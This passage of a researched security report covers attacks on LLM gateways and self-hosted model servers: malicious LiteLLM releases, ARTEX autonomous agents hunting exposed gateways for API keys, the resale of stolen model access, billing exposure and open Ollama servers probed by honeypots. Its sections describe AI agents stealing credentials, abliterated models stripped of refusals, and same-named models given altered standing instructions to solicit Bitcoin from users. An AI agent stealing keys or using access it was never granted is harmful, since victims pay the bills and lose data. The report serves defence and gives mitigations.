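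The number of victims is probably well below 49,000, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. The 49,000 downloads are also fewer than LiteLLM's usual traffic would suggest. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* put that traffic at roughly 3.4 million downloads a day in March, or about 245,000 in the time that the October package was on PyPI. If traffic was similar in October, about four-fifths of downloads were of other versions, probably because many users had set their software to install a particular version.

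*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, advised users who had installed 1.107.0 to delete the malicious file before installing an older version. Python's installer is itself a Python program, so starting it would have run the malware again. Users then had to replace every secret that the machine could reach.

The October attack was separate from an earlier one in March, although both put malicious LiteLLM packages on PyPI. In March a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build system, and used it to obtain the login for publishing to PyPI. The group published two malicious versions, which stayed up for about three hours. Australian police have since charged two alleged members. The October attacker, whom nobody has publicly identified, got in through the master key exposed in May. LiteLLM had moved its releases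 to a separate repository after the March attack, but this did not protect against someone with the owner's token.

### Agents that steal keys to pay for their own models

On 13 November 2026, Amazon published a report on criminals using ARTEX, the attack framework that Microsoft also tracked. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, wrote that the company had recorded requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. The requests arrived at MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of decoy servers, some of which posed as servers running language models.

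The attackers' software used these decoys as if they were its own model servers, probably after finding them in an internet scan and adding them to a list of free servers. A language model retains nothing between calls, so an agent has to resend its instructions and work history each time. According to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), the decoys therefore received the attackers' standing instructions, tool results and notes on hundreds of targets.

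One campaign searched for AI keys in two groups of products. The first group was LiteLLM, One API, New API, Veloera and Sub2API, which pass requests to providers or help people resell access. The second included Dify, FastGPT, Langflow, RAGFlow, Open WebUI, LobeChat and Ollama, which are tools for building AI applications, chatting with models or running them. The campaign's agents found targets through internet scanning services, public records of website certificates, code repositories, container images and Telegram channels.

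Most of the methods the agents used to gain access were simple. Some owners had never finished installing their software, so the first visitor could claim the administrator's account. Others had left management pages open or kept default passwords, including LiteLLM's default master key. The agents also exploited published flaws in Langflow and RAGFlow and a login bypass in the One API family, and used server-side request forgery (SSRF) to reach cloud credentials. Langflow's developers fixed their flaw in version 1.3.0 and RAGFlow's in 0.25.0, but as of mid-November nobody had named a fixed version for the One API bypass.

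The agents graded what they found on three levels. Level 1 was a lead, such as a string that looked like a key. Level 2 was a key that made a working call to a provider, and level 3 required something of measurable value, such as readable data or a balance to spend. The agents gave low value to keys that had been public for more than 30 days, presumably because other thieves would have used them up or the owners would have revoked them. Older keys can still be exploited, however, as the LiteLLM attacker used one exposed more than four months earlier.

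The attackers added working keys to a shared pool behind their own gateway, and the agents used models supplied through that gateway to steal more keys. ARTEX doesn't come with a model and has to call an outside one for every step, so an operator who runs many agents needs a steady supply of paid access. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes another group that used up its paid credits and then ran five cooperating agents through an exposed model server.

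Amazon's evidence comes from what the agents wrote about their work, so it shows their methods better than their results. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that the records come from decoys, not from investigations of victims. The number of gateways the agents emptied and the cost of the stolen keys to their owners remain unknown. In a second campaign in the same records, the agents used deepfake video to try to get past identity checks at two cryptocurrency exchanges, but the checking company's server rejected every recorded attempt.

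On the same day, the FBI issued an alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). It reports that attackers were using the framework by August and that some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one case, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they broke into ConnectWise Cloud Backup and could then reach more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version were still circulating. By early November, researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet.

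According to the FBI, attackers mostly ran ARTEX on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because these models were capable and cheap and didn't visibly refuse requests described as security testing. Even a small balance of credit is therefore worth stealing, since each dollar pays for many more steps than it would on a top-priced model.

### A gateway used to mine cryptocurrency

Some intruders use a compromised gateway to mine cryptocurrency rather than to access models. On 12 June 2026 the security company Darktrace noticed a customer's AWS server, named LiteLLM-Proxy, repeatedly contacting computers that coordinate cryptocurrency mining. The server had just downloaded XMRig, a common mining program, according to Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware*. It passed requests to Bedrock, had permission to use the models there, and accepted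 remote logins from the entire internet. Darktrace alerted its customer, and the server later shut down.

When Darktrace published the case in July, outside specialists disagreed about its significance. Malone told SiliconANGLE (2026) that attackers had broken into cloud servers the same way since at least 2018, guessing passwords for an open remote login and then installing a miner. Malone thought the gateway mattered only because it increased the possible damage. Jason Soroko of the certificate-management company Sectigo thought the choice of server was the most important part of the case.

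The evidence favours Malone's reading. Darktrace itself concludes, in KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, that mining was the only apparent result. The intruder seems to have treated the gateway like any other computer with a processor to exploit. But the server had cloud permissions to run models on Bedrock, so the intruder could have sold access to Claude without finding an API key.

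### When a gateway is worth the risk

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the insurer's 20 applications holds its own keys and has a 2% chance each year of a leak that costs $10,000. The expected loss is 20 × 0.02 × $10,000, or $4,000 a year. If the applications instead share a gateway with a 2% chance each year of a break-in that exposes all the keys, the expected loss is still $4,000, but the insurer could lose $200,000 at once. A gateway is safer only if its operator makes a break-in less likely than a leak from an ordinary application, or limits what an intruder can take.

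A competent security team can probably do both, because it has one server to watch instead of 20 programs. A gateway set up hastily and left on the public internet is likely to be worse than no gateway. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a set of 14 decoys, some imitating LiteLLM, that received its first malicious request within five hours.

| Setting | What it would stop or limit | What it leaves open |
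|---|---|---|
| Administration pages reachable only from the firm's own network | Logins with default keys, and strangers claiming unfinished installations | Attacks by people already inside the network |
| A long random master key, replaced after any exposure | Guessing, and later use of a leaked key | Flaws that bypass the login |
| Spending caps and model limits set at the provider | Large bills from provider keys copied off the gateway | Use up to the cap |
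| Cloud permissions that cover only the models in use | Moving from the gateway into storage or starting new machines | Running the permitted models |
| Outgoing connections only to approved addresses | Sending stolen keys out, and contact with mining computers | Misuse of the approved services |
| Fixed software versions, updated after a delay | Malicious releases that last a few hours | Known flaws, until the update |

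The first setting matters most because it would have kept outsiders from reaching most of the weaknesses that Amazon described. If applications elsewhere need the gateway, the operator can expose only the address that accepts prompts. That address still needs to require a login and be patched quickly, because an intruder may find a flaw there.

Limits and logs at the provider matter almost as much, and an operator who has already set budgets in the gateway can easily overlook them. If someone copies a provider's key and uses it from another computer, the gateway has no record of it, so the operator also has to watch usage in the provider's account pages.

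The last row of the table contains a conflict, because delaying an update helps avoid malicious releases but leaves the gateway exposed to flaws that the new version fixes. Waiting a day before installing any new version would have avoided all three malicious LiteLLM releases of 2026, none of which was available for more than about three hours. A reasonable compromise is to delay routine updates but install a security fix as soon as the developers have announced it and someone has checked the announcement.

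Canary credentials can give early warning of an intruder who gets past all of this. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that ARTEX agents touched a canary in all 59 test runs in AWS, usually within five minutes. Tracebit sells canaries and set up the tests itself, so the rate may be lower elsewhere. The FBI's follow-up notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), also lists bursts of automated requests and programs that identify themselves with the word "artex" as signs of an attack. An attacker can easily remove the name, but would have to slow the agents down to hide the bursts.

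A gateway makes part of the recovery from a break-in much quicker. The insurer can replace its four provider keys in one place, and the 20 applications keep working with their existing substitute keys. But if the intruder copied the gateway's database or could create keys, the operator also has to replace the substitute keys and look for any that the intruder added.

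## How stolen access is resold and how the bill grows

Software that lets a firm share four keys among 20 applications can just as easily share stolen keys among paying strangers. In May 2024, Sysdig described thieves who seemed to be doing this and called the practice LLMjacking. The name follows cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

### The first cases, in 2024

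The thieves broke into a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and found cloud credentials there. Their script could check credentials for ten AI services, including Bedrock, OpenAI and Mistral. They tried to use Claude through the victim's cloud account, and some of their requests carried the signature of OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that forwards users' requests using a pool of keys. The proxy adds the key itself, so a buyer never sees it and can't copy or resell it.

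Sysdig estimated that such a theft could cost the owner of an account with Claude 2 more than $46,000 a day. AWS then let a customer process up to 500,000 tokens a minute in a region, at an average of $0.016 per thousand. Running at that limit in four regions all day gives

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

This figure is a worst-case estimate, not a bill that anyone received. It assumes that half the tokens are output, which cost three times as much as input tokens. If 90% of the tokens were input, the same traffic would cost about $27,600.

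Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model. Over several months, Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock by attackers, including 61,000 within three hours on 11 July and 15,000 on 24 July. An owner who checked usage once a day could have not noticed the larger burst until it was over.

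By then the thieves were also trying to enable models themselves, whereas in the spring they had used models that the victim had already enabled. Some who had previously avoided accounts that logged prompts now switched the logging off, though CloudTrail still recorded which model they called. According to *LLMjacking*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, Microsoft went to court in January 2025 against a syndicate called Storm-2139 that had used such methods against several providers.

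### What Google found in 2026

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026, was written by staff at Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which had investigated break-ins at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the report's main figures: charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut the thieves off. Actual bills had reached the worst case Sysdig estimated in 2024.

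However, Google chose which cases to describe. Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, notes that the company doesn't give the number of victims or the total loss, so nobody can calculate an average from its figures.

In several cases the victim had never used the model service. David (2026) explains in *LLMjacking*, a summary of Google's findings, that thieves used stolen keys to switch on Bedrock or the Gemini API and then ran up the bill within minutes or hours. Such a company has no normal usage to compare the activity with, and probably nobody watching for charges. Google advises companies to deny access to model services by default and to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical incident.

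A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 got in through a badly configured key for a service account, which is a login for software. The group gave itself access to a model API and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes an attacker who kept creating service accounts and deleting them soon afterwards, while checking the provider's billing page to see how much the victim had been charged. This method, which Google calls "burn and rotate", gets around limits on individual service accounts, so an operator needs a limit on the whole cloud account.

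### From finder to buyer

The trade has four roles, although one group may fill several. A finder collects keys or open servers, a tester checks whether they work, a reseller pools them and sells access, and a buyer sends the prompts.

Finders can buy data stolen from infected computers instead of searching public code. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by the login-software company Okta, examines one batch of such data, taken from 5,871 machines in 162 countries and released free on Telegram in August 2026. Okta found 24 working API keys for AI services in it, or about one for every 245 machines, and 164 unexpired access tokens for Anthropic accounts. Dealers give such batches away to attract subscribers, so the data they charge for may well contain more working credentials.

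Testing takes seconds, as the decoy experiments showed. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which thieves added exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes. Unit 42 calls these services transfer stations, and Google calls them LLM Mixers. Many run on New API or One API, two of the gateways that ARTEX agents search for keys. The software switches between stolen keys, hides where requests come from and charges each buyer for use. Sellers advertise on marketplaces such as Taobao, mostly in Chinese, and on Telegram.

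The best-known reseller is Jet Night, which offered an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. Duggan says a legitimate equivalent typically costs $100 to $250. Google believes that Jet Night depends on stolen keys to make a profit. Like an ordinary software company, the service posted notices on Telegram when it was down.

Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* documents an earlier supply chain, active in December 2025 and January 2026. One set of machines scanned the internet for exposed model servers. Machines linked to a marketplace called silver.inc then tested the servers the scans had found, and the marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers. According to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, Pillar's honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation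 Bizarre Bazaar’* reports that the attacks mainly affected self-hosted servers, including test machines that their owners had left open.

Those sessions took place on decoys, so they indicate how actively the attackers were searching, not how many real servers they exploited. Pillar advises operators to require a login on every model server, which it expects to stop opportunistic attacks of this kind. It also recommends limiting bursts of requests and blocking the range of network addresses the operation used.

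Some cheap access comes from promotional credits and free trials rather than stolen keys. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) reports discounts of 70% to 90% and describes a service called Poison Claude, which collected $100 bonus credits from AWS and used them to run Claude for its customers. A configuration mistake revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Credits for start-ups are larger, with Google offering up to $350,000 and Anthropic up to $100,000. Fraudsters also register accounts in bulk to collect free trials. In one month, Okta counted more than 105,000 sign-up attempts at one AI video company from only 251 network addresses.

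Other resellers split one paid subscription among many people. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, lists open-source programs for this and other kinds of resale. The developer of one such program advertises a dollar of model credit for 0.2 yuan, or about three US cents. A buyer can tell from such a low price that something is wrong, but not whether the loss falls on someone whose key was leaked or on a provider giving away credits.

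### What buyers use it for

Sysdig has the most direct evidence of how stolen access is used, because in 2024 it could read the prompts. About 95% were for role-play, in which the model plays a character and the user talks to it, usually about sex. Many such users connect through SillyTavern, a chat program that requires them to supply their own access to a model. Four in five prompts were in English and one in ten in Korean. These figures may not represent the whole market, because they exclude thieves who checked for logging and stayed away, and because a role-player sends far more prompts than someone with a single question.

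Some buyers want models that they can't legally get. Sysdig found a student at a Russian university using stolen AWS credentials to get Claude's help with a chatbot project, and identified the university from names in the prompt. The evidence for China is less direct. Okta thinks it highly probable that people there use such services to get around regional restrictions, based partly on the networks and email services used for fake accounts.

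Unit 42 found that many customers of transfer stations were developers looking for a lower price, though it doesn't give a number. The seller can send these customers' prompts to a worse model than the one they paid for, and can search the prompts for passwords and other secrets.

Criminals also use stolen access to attack other people, and the ARTEX agents' own notes are strong evidence of this. Unit 42 warns that rival states can use transfer stations to train their own models on better models' answers, but it gives no example.

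### How fast the bill grows

The owner's loss depends on four quantities:

loss = requests per second × tokens per request × price per token × seconds until access is cut

Input and output have different prices, so it is easier to work out the cost of one request and multiply by the rate and the time. Suppose a thief takes the insurer's key at nine on a Friday evening and sells access to people who run coding agents. Together they send five requests a second, slightly below the rate of the July 2024 burst. Each request has 20,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At the illustrative prices used earlier, $5 and $25 per million tokens, the input costs 10 cents and the output 2.5 cents. The bill therefore grows by

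5 × $0.125 × 3,600 = $2,250 an hour

If nobody notices until nine on Monday morning, 60 hours later, the insurer owes $135,000.

Halving any of the four quantities halves the loss. The insurer can't control how long the thief's prompts are, but it can limit the rate, restrict the key to cheaper models and cut off access sooner. If the key worked only with a model priced at a tenth as much, the same weekend would cost $13,500.

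Google's Jet Night case shows why the number of requests alone is a poor guide to cost. Someone made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and the victim's bill came to almost $1 million. Duggan and Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, both attribute these figures to the same case, but neither makes clear that the whole bill came from those eight hours. If it did, each call cost nearly $2 on average, enough for about 400,000 input tokens at the illustrative price. The calls that drained a decoy OpenAI key in the Stony Brook experiment averaged 126,000 input tokens. At that length, 500,000 calls would cost $315,000. With the 4,000-token prompt and 500-token answer from the start of this report, they would cost $16,250. Jet Night's customers may have sent very long prompts or used a more expensive model, but it seems at least as likely that the bill covers a longer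 period.

The reseller probably earned much less than the victim lost. At $60 each, a reseller would have to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to match a $1 million bill. Since the reseller doesn't pay for the tokens, any subscription is worth selling, however much the subscriber uses.

The theft at METR reached $600,000 mainly because it lasted three weeks, at an average of only about $28,600 a day. According to METR (2026), nobody noticed because staff run large experiments and were used to heavy usage and strange error messages, and not everyone could see refused requests on the internal usage page. The provider had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no growing invoice to alert staff. METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

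### Caps, quotas, alerts and prepaid credit

A cap limits how much an account can spend in total, while a quota limits how fast it can spend. An alert only sends a message. With prepaid credit, service stops when the money runs out. The table applies each to the insurer's weekend, assuming the provider measures usage instantly.

| Control | Spending over the weekend | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
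| None | $135,000 | |
| Alert at $500, which nobody reads until Monday | $135,000 | Depends on someone acting |
| Alert at $500, and someone revokes the key an hour later | $2,750 | Needs staff on duty at night |
| Cap of $500 a day | At most $2,000 | Stops the insurer's own service too |
| Quota of 100,000 tokens a minute | About $2,140 | Delays staff at busy times |
| $1,000 of prepaid credit without automatic top-up | $1,000 | Service stays down until someone pays |

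The cap has the most awkward side effect, because it can lock out the insurer's own staff. The thief's customers would use up the $500 in just over 13 minutes, and staff would have no model until the allowance reset at midnight, when the same thing would happen again. Someone who only wanted to disrupt the call centre could use up the cap on purpose. The insurer can reduce this risk by giving each application its own key and cap, so that a stolen key stops only one application. A quota causes less disruption because staff can still get some answers, but a thief who goes unnoticed for months can run up a large bill under it. Sysdig also warned in 2024 that a thief who uses the full quota can shut out the owner.

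A customer's post on Google's developer forum, *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, gives an idea of how much a quota can save. Someone had used the customer's key to make more than a billion requests in about a month, and Google's systems refused 99% of them for exceeding a limit. The remaining 1% cost $6,909. If all the requests had gone through at the same average price, the bill would have been about $690,000. This probably overstates the saving, because automated programs often retry refused requests.

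All these controls work less well if the provider is slow to count usage. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, written by a relative of the owners of a Brazilian tyre shop, describes a $14,000 bill. An automatic warning arrived two hours after the attack, and the billing data took ten hours to appear. In the insurer's case, a cap that relied on figures ten hours old would let the thief spend $22,500 before it took effect. A customer should therefore find out whether a provider's cap acts on live usage or on billing records, and whether it stops spending or only sends an alert.

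OpenAI and Anthropic let customers set usage caps on keys, according to Okta, but METR's key had no such option. Reports of the resale market led Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, to call on providers to offer strict caps that stop an application as soon as its spending reaches a chosen amount. The resale market gives thieves a reason to look for even small unprotected applications.

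A thief with enough control of an account can remove its limits. Unit 42 describes attackers who used stolen developer accounts to lift billing limits and turn off alerts and logs. The login that runs the model should therefore not have permission to change the budget. For most customers, it is sensible to set a tight quota, an alert a little above normal daily spending that reaches someone at any hour, and a cap at a few times the alert level in case nobody responds. A hobbyist whose application can safely go offline can use a small prepaid balance instead.

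### Who pays

The account holder usually pays for stolen use, at least at first, because AWS and Google both hold customers responsible for their keys. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that the $82,314 bill went to a small development company in Mexico, which had received no adjustment by early March. In the $6,909 case, the customer quoted Google's support staff as saying that any use not caused by a direct error on Google's side generally counts as "valid usage", even if the customer didn't intend it.

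Under that rule, much depends on what counts as Google's error. The tyre shop's relative argues that AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, gave an existing key access to Gemini without clear consent. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, the disputed key was created in 2018 for Google Maps. The owner of a key like that has a better case than someone who published a Gemini key by mistake, because Gemini didn't exist when the older key was created.

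Refunds are hard to document. The $19,000 dispute was still open after 60 days, and in *Unauthorized Gemini API usage caused $3,700 bill* a customer reports that an appeal stalled after Google passed it to a specialised team. Another customer posted *[Urgent] ~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key* publicly because Google staff had helped resolve similar complaints, which suggests that some customers got relief. Forum posts can't show how often that happens, because people who got their money back quickly had little reason to post. Unit 42, which sees larger companies' cases, found that victims had very little chance of recovering the money, and warns that the cost could bankrupt a smaller business.

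The provider bears the cost when the stolen usage was already free, as it was at METR and in the trial-credit schemes. Providers also have reason to stop thefts from paying customers before they lead to billing disputes. Okta reports that some providers now detect hijacked accounts, log the user out and remove the stored payment card.

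## Self-hosted servers reachable without a login

Some self-hosted servers accept requests from anyone who finds their address, so a thief can run a model at someone else's expense without a stolen key. Most research on these servers concerns Ollama, a free program that lets people download open-weight models and run them on their own computers with a few commands.

### How a private server becomes public

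Ollama has no login of its own. Its *FAQ* says it listens by default only on 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, so only programs on the same machine can send it prompts. If someone changes this setting to let other machines connect, they can send prompts without logging in to Ollama.

Suppose a programmer at the insurer installs Ollama on a rented GPU machine to summarise claim files. Colleagues can't reach the model from their desks, so the programmer changes the listening address to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on every address the machine has. If one of those is a public internet address and no firewall blocks the traffic, strangers can use the model too.

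Containers can expose a server without anyone changing that setting. A program in a container runs on a private network, and outsiders can reach it only if the operator publishes a port (a numbered entrance) on the host machine. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that the example command in Ollama's instructions for Docker, the most common container software, publishes the port on all of the host's addresses. Blocking the port with ufw, a Linux firewall, doesn't close it, because Docker routes the traffic around ufw. The operator has to publish the port on 127.0.0.1 instead. Before Docker version 28.0.0, even that left the port open to other machines on the same part of the local network.

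Tunnelling services such as ngrok can also make a server public by giving a computer behind a home router its own web address. Ollama's FAQ includes commands for two such services, but neither command adds a login.

Users have been asking for a built-in login for Ollama since October 2023, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*. In September 2024 Ollama's founder rejected working code for one and recommended putting a proxy in front of the server. The founder argued that operators need different kinds of login, which existing proxy software already provides. LeakIX, which scans the internet for exposed systems, calls this negligence. It compares Ollama to the database MongoDB, which had no login by default when attackers wiped more than 27,000 databases in January 2017.

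The founder's argument makes sense for a company with network administrators, but many people who run Ollama have never set up a proxy. Redis, a database program, adopted a compromise in 2016 by refusing outside connections unless the operator explicitly allows them. Ollama could do the same without supporting every kind of login.

### What a stranger can do

A stranger usually starts by requesting the list of installed models. The names on it can identify the organisation running them, as some custom models' names did when Cisco examined open servers in 2025.

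The stranger can then run any model on the list. The owner pays for the electricity or the rented machine, and may also have to wait while the stranger's requests are processed. By default, Ollama processes one request at a time for each model and queues up to 512 more. If each answer took ten seconds, a full queue would delay the insurer's staff by about 85 minutes.

Ollama also accepts commands that change the server. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, from the newsletter insecurestack, describes a test in which the writer deleted a model from their own server without credentials. A stranger can also fill the disk by telling the server to download models, or steal a private model's weights by telling the server to upload the model to an outside registry. Perhaps the least noticeable change is to create a model with the same name as one the owner uses but different standing instructions,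 because the owner's programs would keep calling it by name.

An open server can also cost its owner money for tokens. Ollama sells access to large models that run in its own data centres, and these appear beside the local ones in a server's list of models. If the owner has signed in to an Ollama account, a stranger can send prompts to the cloud models through the open server and use up the owner's allowance. Cornelißen reports that the security company Rapid7 scanned for open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026 and found that 79% listed at least one cloud model.

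The share at risk is probably well below 79%, because a server can list a cloud model without being signed in. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it couldn't tell how many accounts were usable. Rapid7 found no case in which a stranger had used an owner's subscription, according to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*. An operator who needs only local models can remove the risk by switching off Ollama's cloud features.

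### How many servers are open

Published counts range from about 1,100 to 175,000, largely because researchers have counted different things. Cisco and insecurestack searched Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) used FOFA, a similar search engine. Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, reported a one-day snapshot in *Ollama Drama* (2025). It also worked with SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, on a much longer study, *Silent Brothers*. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites two further counts, one from Shodan and one from a study by Xu and colleagues that lasted almost a year.

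| Source | Date or period | What it counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | Entries in FOFA | 155,423 |
| Cisco | 2025 | Entries in Shodan | 1,139 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Servers found by its own scan | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, published in early 2026 | Every host seen at least once | 175,108 |
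| LeakIX | Early 2026 | Servers without a login | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Entries in Shodan | Over 25,000 |
| Xu and colleagues, cited by Elzer and colleagues | 362 days | Every endpoint seen during the period | 152,137 |
| Shodan, cited by Elzer and colleagues | September 2026 | Entries in Shodan | Nearly 20,000 |
| Rapid7, reported by Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | Open servers found by its scan | 7,675 |

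Two of the totals over 150,000 cover most of a year and include every server that was open at any time in that period. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its hosts, about 63,000, only once. Some were probably short experiments, and others may have been computers already counted under another address, since home internet providers often reassign addresses. The FOFA figure is for a single date but is about as large as those two totals, so the index probably still contained many servers that had gone offline.

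SentinelLABS's data also allow a rough estimate for a single day. The scans recorded 7.23 million sightings in 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts accounted for nearly 76% of these sightings, or about 240 per host, which suggests that the scans usually recorded each live server about once a day. If so, roughly 25,000 servers were open on a typical day, close to the Censys and Shodan figures.

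Many of those servers are decoys. More than half of the hosts in Censys's snapshot were in one of Amazon's networks, and over 70% of those ran at least 49 services. At the German hosting company Hetzner, no host ran more than 26. A real model server has little reason to run 49 services, but a decoy does, and Amazon is known to operate many decoys. Censys therefore excluded hosts with more than 45 services, which halved its count. Rapid7 also warned that counts should exclude likely decoys. Together with LeakIX's figure, these results suggest that around 10,000 genuine Ollama servers are open at any one time.

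It's unclear whether the number of exposed servers is growing. Insecurestack compared its count of 25,000 with Cisco's 1,139 and concluded that better indexing by Shodan could not explain a 22-fold rise. But most of the apparent growth seems to come from Cisco's low starting figure, since Censys had already found 21,100 hosts in September 2025, the month to which insecurestack dates Cisco's scan. Shodan's count was also lower in September 2026 than in April.

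Fewer servers answer a prompt than accept a connection. Censys sent two harmless questions to every model listed on the 10,600 servers it found, and about 1,500 servers (14%) answered at least one. Cisco got answers from 214 of the 1,139 servers it found (18.8%). Insecurestack sampled 254 servers in the EU and found that between 8% and 12% had a model loaded in memory at the time.

Some of the servers that did not respond may only have been slow. Ollama removes a model from memory after five minutes of inactivity and reloads it when the next request arrives. Elzer and colleagues timed real calls and built a delay of 52 to 54 seconds into their decoys to imitate this loading. A researcher who stops waiting after half a minute would record a working server with that delay as unresponsive. These figures are therefore best treated as minimums, and the number of genuine servers that someone without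 a login could use on a given day, if willing to wait, is probably in the low thousands.

### What visitors tried on four decoys

Elzer and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, built a decoy that accepts the same commands as Ollama but has no model behind it. They ran four copies from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two on rented machines in Frankfurt and two on the university's network. At each site, one decoy gave fixed answers, while the other kept a record of what a visitor had done during the previous half hour, did simple arithmetic, and repeated a word when asked. If a visitor told this second decoy to download a model, that model appeared in its list of available models.

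Over 84 days, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 network addresses, an average of 866 requests per decoy per day. The average is misleading because a typical address sent only two or three requests to a decoy, while one address sent 63,690, more than a fifth of the total.

| Purpose of request | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out which models or software version the server had | 230,841 | 79.4% |
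| Running a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Downloading, creating, uploading or deleting a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Most visitors were thus collecting information about the server, and some were harmless. Shodan and Censys have to send such requests to compile their counts, and Elzer and colleagues caution against treating all this traffic as malicious. Many visitors also seemed to know already what software the server ran, since only 1,072 IP addresses requested its front page, the obvious place to check. The others may have found the server through a search engine such as Shodan.

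Even the requests to run a model were mostly tests. About 60% of the prompts sent through Ollama's main text-generation command were arithmetic questions, such as seven times eight. Others were instructions to repeat a number or reverse a string of random letters. A correct answer shows that a real model is running, and a wrong one may give some idea of how capable it is.

About one prompt in six was addressed to one of Ollama's cloud models, which suggests that these visitors hoped to find a server connected to someone's paid account. Of the 3,832 requests to download a model, which came from 45 addresses, 501 were for "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models whose weights someone has altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. However, more than half of the download requests used made-up names, apparently to test whether the server would accept download requests. Only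 19 prompts openly asked for harmful material, such as a recipe for methamphetamine.

Another 172 requests included standing instructions telling the model to claim to be Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2, both much stronger than a typical home model. Similarly, Rapid7 found 1,190 real servers whose model lists included names such as GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus, which are closed models that nobody can download. These were probably small models under false names, and someone may be selling access to them as the real thing. Unit 42 also warned about this kind of fraud in its account of the resale market.

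A few visitors tried to do lasting damage. In 29 requests they tried to create models with the same names as well-known ones, and 27 requests contained instructions that would make a model ask its users for Bitcoin donations. Others tried to install cryptocurrency miners or exploit software flaws to read password files and cloud credentials.

The study can't show what a thief would do after finding a real model, because none was running. A visitor who asked a fixed-answer decoy to do a sum would have got the wrong answer and probably left. The better decoys could pass that test but couldn't have written a phishing email or a page of code. Elzer and colleagues saw nobody using the decoys to attack third parties, but a server that can't do useful work would rarely attract such use. Amazon's decoys, which ARTEX agents used as model servers only weeks later, are better evidence on whether such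 attacks happen. The Danish decoys also can't show how often the attempts to run code or steal files would have succeeded.

Rapid7's scan helps fill this gap, because most of the servers it examined were presumably real. It found traces left by strangers on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%). On 3,091 of them, someone had left a marker in the list of models, sometimes containing the server's own address. On 1,817, the list included a model fetched from a bare network address. Whoever runs that address learns from the download that the server accepts commands and can make outbound connections. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November, so the servers' owners had probably not looked at the list for five months.

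### Why tool use changes the harm

SentinelLABS found that more than 48% of open hosts advertised support for tools, and it considers tool support without a login the most serious risk in its data. Tools let a model do more than produce text. Its output can cause the program that called it to act on a real system, for example by searching a database or reading a file.

The label behind the 48% describes only what the model can do. On a plain Ollama server, the program that sends the request also supplies the tools and runs them, so a stranger who sent a list of tools would have to run them on their own computer. Some visitors to the Danish decoys sent lists that included tools for reading and writing files, perhaps hoping that the server would run them. The share of open servers with something valuable connected to them is unknown, but probably much smaller than 48%.

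Serious harm becomes possible when the owner has also exposed the application that uses the model. SentinelLABS gives the example of a stranger who asks a company's document assistant which API keys appear in the company's code. The assistant searches the files with the company's permissions and answers. Rapid7 found embedding models, which convert text into numbers for searching, on 28% of open servers, and suspects that many of them support such assistants. The documents are usually stored in a separate database, so finding an embedding model suggests that they exist but doesn't show that a stranger can read them.

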